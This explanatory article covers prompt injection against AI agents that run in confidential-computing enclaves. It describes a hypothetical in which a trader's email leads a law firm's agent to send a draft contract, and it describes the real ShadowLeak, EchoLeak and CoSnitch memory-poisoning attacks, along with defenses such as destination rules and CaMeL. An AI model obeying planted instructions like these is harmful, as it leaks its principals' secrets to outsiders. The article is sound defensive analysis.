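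Suppose the law firm's model client, the model and the deal register each run in an enclave, and attested channels connect them. Independent reviewers have approved the code in all three. The register offers a tool called send_report, which emails a search report and any attachments to an address the caller supplies. The firm allows this tool because its lawyers regularly send such reports to clients.

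A stock trader who suspects a merger emails one of the lawyers about exclusivity clauses. The message includes text that the model will treat as an instruction to attach the current draft contract to a report and send it to the trader. The lawyer then asks the agent whether the contract's exclusivity clause conflicts with anything Ellery has signed. The client searches the lawyer's mail for background and adds the trader's message to the prompt.

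| Check | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The client checks the model's attestation | Pass | The model runs on the approved serving program |
| The model's enclave checks that nobody altered the prompt | Pass | The client sent exactly this text, including the trader's message |
| The client looks up send_report in its list of permitted tools | Pass | The firm allows this tool |
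| The client checks the register's attestation | Pass | The register runs the approved program |
| The register checks the firm's token and the client's attestation | Pass | The call comes from the firm's approved client |
| The register connects to the trader's mail server over TLS | Pass | Nobody on the network can read the contract on its way to the trader |

The hosts of the three machines never see the contract, but the trader receives a complete copy. An enclave protects a computation from those outside it, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection from changing what the computation does.

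Attestation can't detect the change because it identifies the program, which is the same as before. In ordinary software, the program largely determines what happens to the data, but an agent's model chooses each step based on its input, so an email can act as code that nobody reviewed. Forough and colleagues list "unsafe but faithfully executed plans" among the problems confidential computing doesn't prevent. Hashing the input as well, as Omega does, would only give the firm an accurate hash of a prompt that contained the trader's message.

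The firm might notice the outgoing report in its own client's log, but it may have no such log if a provider runs the whole agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, in which a crafted email made the agent search the user's Gmail and visit a web address containing the data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, about two months after learning of it.

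### What else stays exposed around the model

An enclave also leaves data exposed in some ways on the model's side, even when no one tricks the model. The code inside the enclave can restrict most of these exposures, but only if its developers wrote it to.

| What stays exposed | How someone could get it | What the enclave's code can do |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext in the context and the key-value cache | Through a flaw in the serving program, or by testing guesses against a cache that customers share | Separate customers' caches and erase them after use, but it can't avoid holding the text during the request |
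| Long-term memory | Through a later conversation that retrieves the wrong notes | Encrypt each user's notes separately, record their sources and delete old ones |
| Answers | The service sends one customer's answer to another | Encrypt each answer with the key of the customer who asked |
| Logs and traces | Through access to the provider's monitoring system | Release only approved fields, without any text from the conversation |
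| Later training | A future model repeats parts of the text to other users | Refuse to export conversations, but it can't control copies that have already left |

Memory also gives a prompt injection more time to work. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported on CoSnitch, a set of Copilot flaws found by the security company Varonis. The attack used malicious links and planted text in Copilot's persistent memory. An instruction stored there can influence later conversations, even if the user deletes the message that carried it. Encrypting the memory wouldn't help, because the agent decrypts the planted note along with the real ones. If the code recorded that a note came from an outside document, it could at least treat the note as less trustworthy.

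Encrypting each answer with the right customer's key protects against mix-ups that happen after encryption, but not before it. Suppose a server processes requests from the law firm and a bank together, and the two answers get swapped. If the swap happens in a gateway outside the enclave, the bank receives ciphertext it can't read. If a bug inside the enclave assigns the answer to the wrong customer before encryption, the program encrypts the law firm's answer with the bank's key, and the bank can read it.

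A trace is a step-by-step record that developers use to find out why an agent went wrong. It's most useful when it contains every prompt and tool result, but full traces of the deal team's agent would save another copy of the contract with every call to the model. Code in the enclave could record only each tool's name and how long each step took, but that would make some failures much harder to explain.

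Training is the hardest exposure to reverse, because deleting the contract later wouldn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. If the provider's terms allow training on conversations, an approved program may export those conversations for training and still pass attestation. The firm would need both terms that forbid training and a program with no export function. The terms also have to cover any copies the provider keeps for safety monitoring.

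### Giving the model less to leak

The most direct defense is to remove secrets before they reach the model. The client could replace Northgate with "Company A" and Ellery with "Company B", keep the list of real names in its own enclave, and restore the names in the answer it shows the lawyer. This *redaction* protects the names from both the model's provider and prompt injection.

It is difficult to do completely. A contract may refer to a party by an abbreviation, a former name or the address of its headquarters. Suppose the software catches each of 200 references with 99% reliability, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that it misses at least one is

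1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

Real software would do better on exact repetitions of a name and worse on unusual references. Even if it removed every reference to the target, a stock trader could still identify the company from a price of several billion dollars, an industry and the location of two factories. Removing those details too would hide the deal better, but the model might then be unable to answer questions about them.

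An agent also has to undo the redaction to use its tools. The deal register has no entry for "Company B", so the client must insert Ellery's real name before sending the query. But if it restored names in every outgoing call, the trader would receive them along with the draft. The client should therefore restore a name only in the fields that need it, such as the search field of find_agreements.

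Restricting the agent's credentials also reduces what it can leak. Copilot could read everything the employee could read, so a single email could expose data unrelated to the employee's question. The law firm could give its agent a token that opens only the folder for this merger and expires when the task ends. The trader could still steal the contract, because the agent needs it, but not the files of the firm's other clients.

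The firm could also keep outsiders' text away from the model. Aim Labs notes that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have stopped EchoLeak. That may suit an assistant that summarizes internal meetings, but it doesn't suit a merger, where the other side emails drafts that the lawyer wants the agent to read.

### Destination rules and human approval

A rule about destinations can stop data from leaving even after the model follows a planted instruction. The law firm could restrict send_report to addresses on the client's contact list. The model would still produce the call with the trader's address, but the client would reject it. If this rule is part of the attested client, the host can't remove it without changing the measurement.

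EchoLeak shows how such a rule can fail. Copilot's rule covered the domain that received the request, but the Teams service on that domain passed the request to an unapproved domain. A rule therefore has to account for what an approved service will do with the data. For the register, this means checking both the tool server's identity and the email address inside the call. Omega's policy language can express rules like these.

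Strict rules also prevent legitimate work. In Maloyan and Namiot's tests of AttestMCP, banning all data flows between servers stopped agents from completing about a third of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Asking the user to approve each flow let agents complete most of those tasks but also let far more attacks through.

Approval works best when requests are rare and show what data will be sent. Seeing the trader's address and the attached draft would probably give the lawyer a reason to refuse, which a request that only names send_report does not. But approval would not have stopped EchoLeak in its original form, because programs normally load images without asking. To stop it, the client would have to treat an image address in an answer as an outgoing message, or block all external images.

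### How often current models follow planted instructions

These defenses would matter less if the model ignored instructions in documents. Reddy and Gujral recommend marking external text so that the model treats it as having no authority. Because the model still reads the planted text, the marking helps only to the extent that the model follows it.

Developers have trained models to be much more resistant to prompt injection. They now often include results for these attacks in a system card, their report on a new model's tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 covers attacks on several kinds of agent. The table combines figures from The Decoder and VentureBeat. Some of the tests came from Gray Swan, a security company that also runs public competitions in attacking agents. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one such competition in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic,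 Meta and government institutes in the US and Britain.

| Model | Test | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt, no extra safeguards | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt, with safeguards | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
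| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The rate depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat's headline figure for Anthropic's browser agent was 31% before its safeguards engaged, several times the rate for coding. A law firm should therefore look for a test that resembles its own agent, with long documents from outsiders and a tool that can send messages. Anthropic has released newer models since these tests, including the one Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

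The zero for Opus 5 is a large improvement, but it doesn't establish that the attack is impossible. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level and if the scenarios resemble real use. The general test found a rate of about that size. Suppose the trader targets 50 law firms and has an independent 2% chance at each. The chance of at least one success is

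1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%

The chances wouldn't be independent, because many firms use the same model. The same text may fail against all of them, or work against all of them until the developer fixes the weakness. An attacker who can buy access to the model can also search privately for a text that works before sending any email.

These rates make a careful user's agent much safer than it was a year ago, but they are less reassuring for a secret that would be worth millions to a trader. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The firm still needs a defense that works after an injection succeeds.

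### CaMeL: keeping track of where data came from

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL to provide that defense. They assume in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that the model will sometimes follow planted instructions, so CaMeL limits what can happen when it does.

CaMeL divides the work between two models. The planning model writes a short program of tool calls from the user's request alone, without seeing the contents of the emails, contracts or records that the program will handle. The reading model extracts information from those documents but can't call tools. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these labels against the firm's rules before every tool call.

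For the lawyer's question about Ellery, the program might produce these values:

| Value | Source | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft contract | The deal team's folder | The deal team |
| Target's name | The draft contract | The deal team and the register |
| Earlier agreements | The register | The deal team |
| Answer | The draft contract and the earlier agreements | The deal team |

The trader's instruction can't add a call to send_report, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the trader's email. Suppose the lawyer had instead asked the agent to send the draft to whoever wrote about exclusivity clauses. The program would then include send_report, with an address taken from the trader's email. The interpreter would find that the trader isn't allowed to receive the contract and would block the call or ask the lawyer.

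The labels also work where a list of permitted tools doesn't, because the firm can let its agent use the same tool to send the contract only to the deal team and public information to anyone. An ordinary destination rule would have to allow or forbid an outside address regardless of the message's contents.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a smaller drop than Maloyan and Namiot measured when they banned flows between servers, but the test sets and models differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may write the programs better.

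The guarantee covers only what the tools do, so the trader's email could still cause the reading model to report that there is no conflict, and the interpreter would deliver this false answer to the lawyer. CaMeL also has difficulty with tasks whose next step depends on what a document contains. If the lawyer asks the agent to "do what the client's email asks", the planning model can't write a complete program without reading the email.

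Blocking EchoLeak's route would require a separate rule. The data left when the client displayed the answer and loaded an address in it, so the interpreter would have to treat displaying an answer as an outgoing call and check any address in it first.

CaMeL and an enclave work well together because each defends against an attacker that the other doesn't. The enclave would protect the interpreter and its rules from the host, and the buyer could check the attestation to confirm that the firm's agent uses the approved versions of both. The firm would still have to decide who may receive each kind of document and update those decisions as people join and leave the deal. If the labels are too strict, the interpreter will keep prompting the lawyer for permission, and the lawyer may start to approve every request without reading it.
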